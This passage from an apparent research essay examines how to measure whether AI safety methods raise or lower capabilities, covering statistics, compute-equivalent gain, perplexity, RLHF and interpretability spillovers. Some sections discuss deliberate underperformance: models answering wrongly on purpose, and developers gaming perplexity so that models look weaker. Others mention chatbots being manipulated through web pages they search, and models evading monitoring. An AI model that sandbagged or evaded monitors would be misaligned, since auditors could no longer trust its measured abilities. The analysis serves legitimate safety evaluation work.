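Suppose the original model scores 60, the treated model 62 and the control 63. The treated model scores two points higher than the original, which is what a developer gains by adopting the whole method. But it scores one point lower than the control, which had ordinary training, so the safety idea itself lowered capability by a point.

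Huang and colleagues' four models don't include such a control. Part of the loss they found may come from intensive retraining on a small dataset. Retraining on a thousand recipes, for example, might also have caused some loss.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use both kinds of baseline for a different method. They train a reasoning model to identify malicious requests in its reasoning, and mix in mathematics, coding and other general problems to preserve those skills. They define the overall safety tax by comparing the final model with the original. For each small step of training, however, they compare the combined update with one that uses only the general problems. The second comparison is closer to a proper control, because practice at mathematics can hide the damage done by safety training. They report that this combined training made models with between 1.5 billion and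 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning ability.

### Compute, data, tests and model size

A safety method often gives a model something extra, such as more training, better data or more time to reason, that could raise its scores by itself. The SafeChain dataset, for example, contains reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Training a weaker model on such text might improve its reasoning even if every example were about refusing harmful requests. A control trained on harmless examples written by the same larger model would show how much of any gain came from the source of the data.

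Extra reasoning time is easier to control for. Suppose safety training leads a model to write twice as much before answering, and its mathematics score rises by ten points. Researchers can retest the original and safety-trained models with the same word limit. If the gain disappears, it came from using more computing power, which users could have requested without the safety training. Researchers should still report the original ten-point gain, because people will use the model without that limit.

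Habits a model picks up in training can also make a capability loss look worse than it is. The reasoning in DirectRefusal is short and always the same, so the treated model may have learned to stop early on mathematics problems that it could still solve. Researchers could check by prompting it to continue or by training it a little more on long solutions. If the score quickly recovers, the method mainly changed how the model uses its abilities. However, short reasoning doesn't always reduce performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning.

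The capability tests should leave room for the model's score to change. A model that scores 91.6% on MATH500 can gain at most 8.4 points, so a method could make it much better at mathematics without raising its score much. The tests should also cover skills that the method doesn't train directly. If the method includes training on mathematics problems, a higher mathematics score is weak evidence of general improvement.

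Testing at one model size may also mislead. All three of Huang and colleagues' models have 32 billion parameters and come from the same Qwen model, so researchers can't tell from them whether the loss grows or shrinks with scale. Small models are much cheaper to treat and test, but a gain that vanishes at larger sizes matters less than one that grows. Testing three or four sizes lets researchers at least see whether the effect is growing or shrinking.

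### How many questions a test needs

Many of the capability changes that matter are only one or two percentage points, too small for ordinary benchmarks to measure reliably. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. If the treated model also scores about 80% on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.79 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points in either direction.

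Giving both models the same questions makes the test more precise. Most questions are easy for both models or too hard for both, so they cancel out, and the uncertainty comes only from questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these are a fraction *q* of *n* questions, the standard error is roughly

√(*q*/*n*).

If 10% of answers change, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error is √(0.1/1,000), or one point, and the margin falls to about 2 points. Researchers can get this improvement without adding questions, but only if they record the result for each question and analyse the answers in pairs.

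Even so, a true gain of one point would produce a statistically significant result only about 17% of the time. To detect a true change *d* in 80% of experiments, the test needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *q*/*d*²

questions. For a one-point change this is about 7,800, and for half a point it is about 31,000. The popular knowledge benchmark MMLU has only about 14,000 test questions. A gentle method that changes fewer answers is easier to test. If only 4% of answers changed, about 12,500 questions would be enough to detect half a point.

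Some noise remains however many questions the model answers, because training the same model twice on the same data in a different random order gives two slightly different models. If the scores of such repeats have a standard deviation of half a point, a result from a single treated model has a margin of error of at least one point. Repeating the training several times reduces this noise, but is expensive for a large model.

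Testing many abilities separately also raises the chance of a false positive. With twelve independent benchmarks and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a significant change even if the method had no effect. A team could then report a surprising gain in coding in good faith. Choosing a single combined score before testing avoids this.

These calculations make some of the safety-tax results less certain. AIME24 has 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is a difference of three answers. GPQA's hardest subset has 198 questions, so DeepSeek32B's one-point loss is a difference of two answers. If we treat the scores as unpaired, the margin of error on that loss is almost ten points, so the true effect could easily be a gain.

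For s1.1-32B, SafeChain's average loss is 7.1 points, with an unpaired margin of error of about 8.7 points, so the interval includes zero. But the simple average gives the 30 AIME questions as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. If every question counts equally, the model went from 586 correct answers out of 728 to 548, a loss of 5.2 points with a margin of about 3.9. This is reasonable evidence of a loss, though its size is very uncertain. DirectRefusal's average loss of 30.9 points, with a margin of about 8, is far too large to be due to chance.

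### "No significant change" and "no externality"

A team that wants to show it has avoided an externality may report that capabilities "did not change significantly". This means only that the data are compatible with no change. A small test will usually give that result even when there is an externality, so a team that tests less thoroughly is more likely to get the result it wants.

In an equivalence test, researchers assume that a method changes a model's score by more than a negligible amount unless the data rule that out. Before collecting data, they choose the largest change they would consider negligible, such as one point either way. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gain of more than a point and one to rule out a loss of more than a point. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between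 −1 and +1.

The table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. It assumes paired questions with 10% of answers changing.

| Questions | Measured gain | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | −1.1 to +2.1 | No | No |
| 10,000 | +0.3 | −0.3 to +0.9 | −0.2 to +0.8 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | +0.9 | +0.3 to +1.5 | +0.4 to +1.4 | Yes | No |
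| 100,000 | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.5 | +0.1 to +0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The first two teams could both report "no significant change", but only the second has evidence that any externality is small. The last team has found a real externality and shown that it is less than one point.

With 1,000 questions, the 90% interval extends 1.6 points each way, so a model could get the same score before and after and still fail. If there is truly no change, it takes about 8,600 questions to give the model an 80% chance of passing. Someone worried only about gains can skip the test for losses and needs only about 6,200.

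Researchers can't use statistics to determine how small a change must be to count as negligible. That depends on how much a point of capability matters, and a point on one benchmark may matter much more than a point on another.

### Compute-equivalent gain

One way to make the points comparable is to estimate how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. This multiple is the method's compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the unit in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, a survey of techniques such as giving models tools, better prompts or several attempts at a problem. Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5 on benchmarks, and some had a gain of more than 20.

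Researchers first need to know how the score rises with compute, ideally from several models built in the same way with different amounts of it. If tenfold compute adds *s* points, a method that adds *g* points has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(*g*/*s*).

Suppose training with ten times the compute raises the score by five points. A method that raises it by one point is then equivalent to using 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times the compute. A method that adds half a point is equivalent to using about 1.26 times the compute, and one that lowers the score by one point is equivalent to using 63% of the compute.

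A one-point gain can matter, because it is equivalent to a 60% increase in training compute, which few developers would turn down if it were free. To rule out gains worth more than 10% extra compute, a funder would need a limit of about 0.2 points. Even a one-sided test would then need roughly 144,000 questions.

Converting a gain into compute also magnifies the uncertainty. A measured gain of one point with a margin of error of two points could be from a loss of one point to a gain of three. That range corresponds to a compute factor between 0.6 and 4.

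The compute estimate depends heavily on the slope *s*. On a benchmark that strong models have almost mastered, tenfold compute might add only one point. A one-point gain would then be equivalent to ten times the compute, rather than the 1.6 times implied by a slope of five points. The formula also assumes a straight line, which is reasonable only for small changes. With a slope of five points, DirectRefusal's 30.9-point loss would be equivalent to training with less than a millionth of the compute, which is not a credible estimate.

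Newer work puts many benchmarks on one scale before making this kind of comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a capability index and estimates of training compute to calculate how much of the improvement in leading models came from more compute and how much from better software. Any capability gain from a safety method would count as better software.

Changes on the same index can be converted into days of progress gained or lost, which are easier to weigh against a safety gain than a percentage on an exam. Epoch AI estimates that leading models gain about 16.6 points a year on the index. At that rate, a method that added one point to a leading model would be equal to about 22 days of progress, if every leading developer adopted it and none already had an equivalent.

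### Perplexity as a yardstick

A more sensitive measure, such as perplexity, would reduce the number of questions needed. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity for a different purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026). He argued that AI developers should use it to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and wouldn't cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

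Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and that models began resolving open mathematical problems when this loss fell to about 0.76.

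The main advantage of using loss in a before-and-after test is precision. A long text gives a graded result for every token, whereas an exam question is only marked right or wrong. Suppose the paired differences between two models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a large sample of text is equivalent to 100,000 independent tokens. The 95% margin on the average difference is then about 0.002, less than 1% of the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

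But perplexity can entirely miss a method's effect on capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures, which compare OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

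| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it is less capable than o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly identical losses, while their index scores rise from 130 to 140.

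Most of the safety methods in this section are applied after pretraining, so they don't change the pretraining loss, even when they change the model's capabilities. DirectRefusal and SafeChain, for example, lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning accuracy by about 31 and 7 points respectively. A ten-point gain would not show up in the pretraining loss either.

Measuring the treated model's perplexity instead could be misleading, because training a model to hold conversations changes the probabilities it assigns, sometimes for the worse. Ren and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.5 points larger in chat models than in base models. A rise in perplexity after safety training might therefore reflect a change in the model's style or confidence rather than a loss of ability.

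*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress perplexity doesn't capture. For 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so improvement at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of other material. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed models, though Kaplan's figures suggest that they too have improved a lot after pretraining.

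Perplexity is also easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single one in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. A developer could also do something less obvious, such as picking tokens that make up 1% of the test text and pushing their probability down to one in a million. The loss on each of those tokens would rise to 13.8, which would raise the average loss by about 0.13, over half the difference between 0.99 and 0.76.

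A safety team that wanted to report no externality would have the same incentive to make its treated model look weak. This problem affects exams as well as perplexity, because a model can give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps give the model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. An auditor could do this to both models in a before-and-after test.

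Some objections to Pachocki's proposal don't apply to measuring one method. A before-and-after test uses the same text for both models, so it doesn't matter that each company measures loss on its own code, which makes Kaplan's and Pachocki's figures incomparable. It also doesn't matter for this test whether limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, though that is a serious problem for a limit on AI development. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous path, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed training environments to some recent incidents.

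Perplexity is therefore a good measure for methods that change pretraining, such as removing dangerous documents from the training data. Even then, a careful team would also complete the later stages of training and run ordinary capability tests. For methods applied after pretraining, those tests have to be the main measure, even though they need so many questions. Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability after training too, along with how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The last two could matter for a safety method that hardly changes a model's test scores.

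### How reporting norms erode

A good test is useful only if researchers keep running it and publish the results. Ren and colleagues doubt that they will. Later work can easily ignore norms such as holding the model constant, as the drift in image corruption research suggests. Guidance from a benchmark's creators has also had little effect, as with BBQ's reading comprehension questions.

At least one field, anomaly detection, is an exception. Researchers there still commonly compare methods on the same model. This may be because a detector is often added to a finished classifier, so keeping the classifier fixed takes no extra effort. Safety training changes the model itself, so a fair comparison requires more training runs and tests. A few examples can't show how often such norms fail, but they fit the explanation that researchers follow them when doing so takes little effort.

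A norm can also survive while recording only half of what matters. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after).

If the score falls from 60 to 55, the tax is 5. If it rises from 60 to 65, the tax is zero, the same as if nothing had changed. This is sensible for a developer who only wants to avoid losses, but a table of taxes calculated this way would hide every externality.

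Their training method has the same bias. At each step, the computer works out two gradients, which are lists of numbers that indicate how to adjust the model's parameters. Call the one for safety *g*ₛ and the one for reasoning *g*ᵣ. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives their inner product, *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ. If it is negative, the safety adjustment will make reasoning worse, by an amount roughly proportional to its size. Sun and colleagues then replace *g*ₛ with

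*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ,

which removes the part that conflicts with reasoning. With *g*ₛ = (3, −1) and *g*ᵣ = (0, 2), the inner product is −2 and the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0).

If *g*ₛ is (3, 1), the inner product is +2, so the safety adjustment will also improve reasoning and the method leaves it unchanged. For small steps, the safety part of the training can therefore raise reasoning ability but not lower it. To avoid externalities as well as taxes, a team could apply the same correction whatever the sign of the inner product, which would give (3, 0) in both cases. It could also leave out the practice problems in mathematics and coding.

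## Results that advance capabilities through the ideas they contain

A safety result can speed up capabilities research without changing any model's benchmark scores, because other people can reuse its ideas. Testing models before and after applying the result would not detect this effect.

A method can also have this kind of spillover, even if its inventors use it cautiously. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers who want to teach models what people value could limit the effect on general capabilities by teaching lasting values, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, instead of people's preferences about tasks. A model trained this way might be no better at coding. But if the researchers also found a more efficient way to train models on human judgements, anyone could use it to train a model on judgements of code.

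### Progress with and without the result

Spillover is a difference between two histories:

spillover = capability progress with the result − capability progress without it.

We can't observe what would have happened if the researchers hadn't published, so estimating it requires guessing who else would have had the idea and when.

Suppose an idea gives AI developers an improvement worth *G* days of ordinary progress. If nobody else would ever have thought of it, every later milestone arrives *G* days early. If another team would have published it a year later, milestones after that year arrive when they would have anyway. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every year and the average wait is *w* years, the expected acceleration of a milestone *t* years away is

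*G* × e^(−*t*/*w*).

The table shows the result for an improvement worth 60 days.

| Average wait for rediscovery | Milestone 1 year away | 3 years away | 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22 days | 3 days | 0.4 days |
| 4 years | 47 days | 28 days | 17 days |
| 10 years | 54 days | 44 days | 36 days |

For a milestone three years away, doubling *G* doubles the acceleration, but raising the average wait *w* from one year to four multiplies it by more than nine. With an average wait of six months, the 60 days would shrink to less than four hours. Researchers can estimate *G* by experiment, but they can't rerun history to find *w*.

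An early advance can attract investment or lead to further ideas, so some of the acceleration may last after other people would have caught up. The formula omits this important effect. However, *G* should be the improvement over the best available alternative. If a cruder technique would have done nearly as well, the idea adds little even if nobody else would have found it.

If another team would soon have published the same safety result, publishing it first gives safety research only a short head start. A researcher who discounts the harm because the result was inevitable should therefore discount the benefit too.

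### Training on human feedback

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When Christiano started working on it at OpenAI in 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, because more ambitious safety methods, such as having models debate each other before a human judge, need much of the same machinery. By the time he left in early 2021, colleagues were working on using RLHF in products.

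In his 2023 defence of RLHF research, Christiano argues that it did little to speed up capabilities. He thinks that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thinks that holding it back would have gained less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed what it could do.

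In a footnote added later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He puts the effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress between 2017 and 2020. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which fits his estimate that he brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

One critic thought this estimate was far too low because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The critic considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic put its effect at about $10 billion in added AI investment.

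Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and designed for conversation, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that crediting $10 billion of investment to ChatGPT, and similar sums to GPT-3, OpenAI's existence, better chips and Google's decisions, can easily add up to more than the total invested.

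Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing when the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which meant ChatGPT's $10 billion would have added 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic expected a larger effect because much of the new money would go directly into building more general AI, and because ChatGPT might have changed how companies competed.

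| Who made the estimate | Cause | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

The last two estimates are for ChatGPT, not RLHF. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. That is roughly ten times Christiano's estimate for his own work, even though the two had agreed on the investment figure.

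Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. The critic pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company to have built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and it had many of the same people. Christiano answered that without him, John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would still have used RLHF or something equally good. The critic found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if colleagues had argued that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. A team with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers would have been much better evidence.

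Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically and aggressively in early 2023, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a commercial product. But other people in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and users could also manipulate the chatbot through the web pages it searched. Comparing Sydney with chatbots trained with RLHF therefore can't isolate RLHF's effect.

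None of these estimates is a measurement, and Christiano was judging his own work. They are still useful for showing how a large sum of money can correspond to a fairly small amount of time, because the $10 billion has to be compared with total investment and then with what investors would have spent later anyway. Both sides ended up estimating ChatGPT's effect in weeks, so they disagreed much less than when they started.

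### The "Hungry Hungry Hippos" case

Interpretability has a clearer example of one team reusing another's idea. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced H3, a network layer meant to help language models handle long texts. Most language models use attention, which compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models carry forward a running summary instead, so the work grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse than attention at modelling language.

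The H3 team looked for the reason with two small artificial tasks. One was based on induction heads, parts of a transformer that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. In this task, a model must recall what came after a special marker. The other task, associative recall, uses several pairs of tokens. After reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the model should answer "2", because 2 came after the first "a".

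| Two-layer model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Earlier state space models failed at associative recall, which attention did perfectly. The H3 team drew on Anthropic's account of induction heads to sketch how a two-layer attention model could solve the task, and designed H3 to have the missing ability. H3 also did better on real text. Interpretability research had supplied both an explanation of what attention was good at and a target for a competing design. A later architecture, Hyena, built on H3, and its developers also credited research on the inner workings of transformers.

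The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 and Hyena as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author still expected the two papers to have little effect on when powerful AI arrives, because their type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. An idea that improves a weaker family of models doesn't advance the state of the art unless that family overtakes the leading models or their developers borrow from it.

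It is also unclear how much H3 depended on the induction heads research. The H3 team took associative recall from older work, so a team without Anthropic's paper might have found the same weakness. The acknowledgement shows that the idea spread, but not how long H3 would have taken without it.

A commenter on the case study wrote that other capabilities papers had credited interpretability, but that, as far as they knew, none of the resulting advances had contributed to leading models. The commenter warned against taking much comfort from this. Few capability ideas of any kind still work at larger scale, so each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect. If one interpretability result in 100 led to a major advance, there would be an 82% chance of no major advance from 20 results and a 37% chance of none from 100.

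Another commenter argued that interpretability is probably harmful on balance, because improving capabilities is easier than aligning models and many more people work on it, so capabilities researchers would make more use of any general insight. This commenter preferred research aimed narrowly at models' values. Someone replied that if capabilities are easy to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way adds little, while one workable idea for alignment could matter enormously if there are very few ways to align a model. The number of people who use an insight is therefore a poor guide to its effect without some idea of what they would have used instead.

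### Interpretability's wider record

In a separate forum debate, a defender of interpretability claimed that it had almost no capabilities externalities, and asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives several candidates:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet.
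- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and another called BASED.
- The discovery of register tokens improved transformers for images.
- Studies of how transformers represent word order led to better positional encodings, which helped make today's very long context windows possible.

The first of these seems to meet the challenge. Zeiler and Fergus's paper was also well known. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) found that it had more than twice as many citations as any other paper in the interpretability research they identified.

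Positional encodings are the example that matters most obviously for current models, but they are a weaker example of an externality. Potts counts them as interpretability "in a broad sense", which includes the informal analysis engineers do to improve their models. Capability gains are the purpose of that work, not a side effect of safety research. A narrower definition leaves fewer examples, and their effect on leading models looks smaller. The claim that there are almost no externalities is too strong for interpretability as a whole, but it could be roughly right for interpretability done for safety.

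Potts's list also includes only successes, with no estimate of how often interpretability research leads to one or how much later the same advance would otherwise have come. Potts thinks the field has done little for safety so far. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. If the safety benefits are small, even a small capabilities externality could outweigh them.

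Interpretability research may also contribute more to capabilities as the field matures. Researchers who discussed whether to publish such work suggested that it had contributed little so far partly because it was still too primitive to be of much use for anything. Tools good enough to find deception in a leading model might also be good enough to show how to improve it. Some of these researchers recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first, and expected a small number of publication decisions to account for most of the effect.

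### Tracing citations

One could look for spillovers systematically by collecting safety papers and counting the capabilities papers that cite them. No published study appears to have done this.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring this effect in *From Insights to Actions*, which studies how interpretability and analysis research has influenced natural language processing, the field that includes language models. Starting with papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, they built a network of 185,384 papers connected by citations. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. Papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models were especially likely to cite them.

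Mosbach and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of those outside interpretability proposed new methods. The 50 most-cited papers outside the field were mostly well-known models, methods and datasets, and interpretability research had strongly influenced only 22 of them by the same measure. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work cites interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

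They also surveyed 138 people in the field, most of whom agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability themselves gave it less credit than others did. This could be because they knew its limits, or because outsiders mostly read its best papers. 31% of respondents said interpretability and analysis was unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest figure for any of the five areas in the survey.

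These results are good evidence that ideas from interpretability spread widely, but they don't measure the size of any capability spillover. "Slower" could mean a week or a year. The survey reached mostly academics and only one industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher. A new method for reducing bias counts as influence just as much as a new method for improving reasoning. The starting set also left out company blog posts and forum articles, where researchers publish much of their interpretability work.

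Other large studies of the literature have had different aims. Toner and Acharya used citations to cluster papers and tracked the growth of safety research over time and across regions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers to measure the divide between safety and ethics. A 2026 project used a language model to identify 2,328 safety papers at three major conferences, and lists citation networks only as possible future work.

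Anyone who did the count would first have to decide which papers are about safety. Toner and Acharya started with 42 possible clusters of papers and kept eight after checking samples by hand. They had particular trouble with a language model cluster that mixed research on how models represent language with general research on building better ones. Ren and colleagues argue that some safety papers would pass for ordinary capabilities research if they were framed differently and had different authors. If such a paper counts as safety research, other capabilities papers that cite it will look like evidence of spillover.

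A citation count would also overstate the use of some results, because researchers cite many papers as background without using them, and understate the use of others, because companies use many ideas without publishing anything. The count for RLHF would be huge, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between Christiano and his critic, who already agreed that people used RLHF and disagreed about what those people would have done without it.

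A more informative study would use citations to find capabilities papers that relied heavily on a safety result. For each paper, researchers could check what it borrowed, test how much the borrowed part helped, and look for independent teams with the same idea. The dates of those teams' work would give a rough estimate of *w*. It would be easy to show what H3 borrowed, but researchers would still need to investigate its effect on leading models and when it would likely have been rediscovered.

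### Expert ratings and questionnaires

Experts can judge a research area before its papers have been cited. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) did this for rival governments that might want to work together, such as those of the United States and China. A country might refuse to cooperate on safety if the work would also improve everyone's AI, or would help its rival more than itself. The researchers rated four areas on both risks, and on the chances of exposing secrets or enabling sabotage.

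| Area | Risk of advancing leading capabilities | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about AI systems | Minimal | It mostly confirms facts about a system without improving it |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Minimal | They write down existing knowledge |
| Research infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | People can use the same software and computers for capabilities work |
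| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | They may include techniques for getting the best performance from a model |

The reasons for the ratings are more useful than the ratings themselves. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full ability need techniques that bring it out, and others can use the same techniques to improve products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later put it in the system prompts of some reasoning models. A hard evaluation can also become a target that developers compete to beat.

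But these ratings are the team's own judgements, not measurements or the results of an expert survey. They also apply only to cooperation, where the partners can avoid riskier topics. Verification is rated minimal partly because partners can avoid the formal methods that could reveal properties of a system its developers didn't know about. The team did not rate interpretability or RLHF, the two areas with the most disputed records.

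Even a perfect rating for a research area would be a poor guide to any single result in it. Most evaluations probably don't help anyone build a better model, but one new prompting technique might help everyone. Ratings of individual results would be more useful if several experts independently estimated the capability gain from each result and how long others would probably take to rediscover it. Other researchers could then compare the estimates with what happened to see how accurate the experts were.

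Questionnaires ask about individual papers, but the papers' own authors usually fill them in. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), for example, includes a completed x-risk sheet with a question about how the work might speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The answer given is that bad actors could use the framework to give AI systems conflicting or harmful goals, and that current AI development already tends towards this outcome. This answer concerns misuse more than capabilities, and it includes no estimate of who might reuse the ideas or how soon others would have had them.

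Researchers also fill in these sheets when they publish, before anyone has built on the work. Anthropic's interpretability team could have truthfully written that its study of induction heads didn't make any model more capable. To foresee H3, the team would have had to think of researchers working on a different architecture who needed to know what attention did well. A questionnaire could at least ask which groups of capabilities researchers would find a result useful, and someone from one of those groups could check the answer.

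### How much safety research depends on capabilities

A 2026 study of 521 AI safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 used a language model to score how far each one's main result depended on advanced AI. There was enough evidence to score 477 of them. These scores do not measure how much each result advanced capabilities.

| Score | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result didn't depend on experiments with AI models | 12.4% |
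| 2 | Models well behind the leading ones were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required a leading model's abilities or access to one | 2.7% |

Among the most-cited quarter of papers, the share with a score of 4 was higher, at 7.3%. Evaluations depended most on strong models, with a median score of 3, while 86.5% of interpretability papers scored 1 or 2. The boundary between 2 and 3 is uncertain. When the study's author scored ten papers by hand, five scores differed from the language model's, all by one level. But the author still found that few results needed a leading model after changing the scoring instructions to favour either side.

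Most of the results in the sample didn't require the best models of their time, though stronger models often helped. This is relevant to the argument that safety researchers have to advance capabilities to study safety. The field may still have needed some capability progress, since even the older models were products of it.

The study measures how much capabilities help safety research, whereas spillover is help in the other direction. A theorem about learning could score 1 because its proof needs no model, and still lead to a much faster training method. A test for deception could score 4 because only the most capable models deceive well enough to be worth testing, even if the results don't help developers make models more capable. Interpretability's low scores are therefore not evidence against spillover, and H3 shows how research on simple models can give other people an idea for a better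 model.

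## Whether such scores could sort automated findings in time

AI agents now produce hundreds of safety findings, so a score for sorting them has to be quick as well as accurate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods.

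Each run dealt with one failure. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum. An agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 AI chip. A separate program then tested the model on three to five safety benchmarks.

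On each benchmark, a method's score was how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, and a method that left the result on either benchmark unchanged would get zero.

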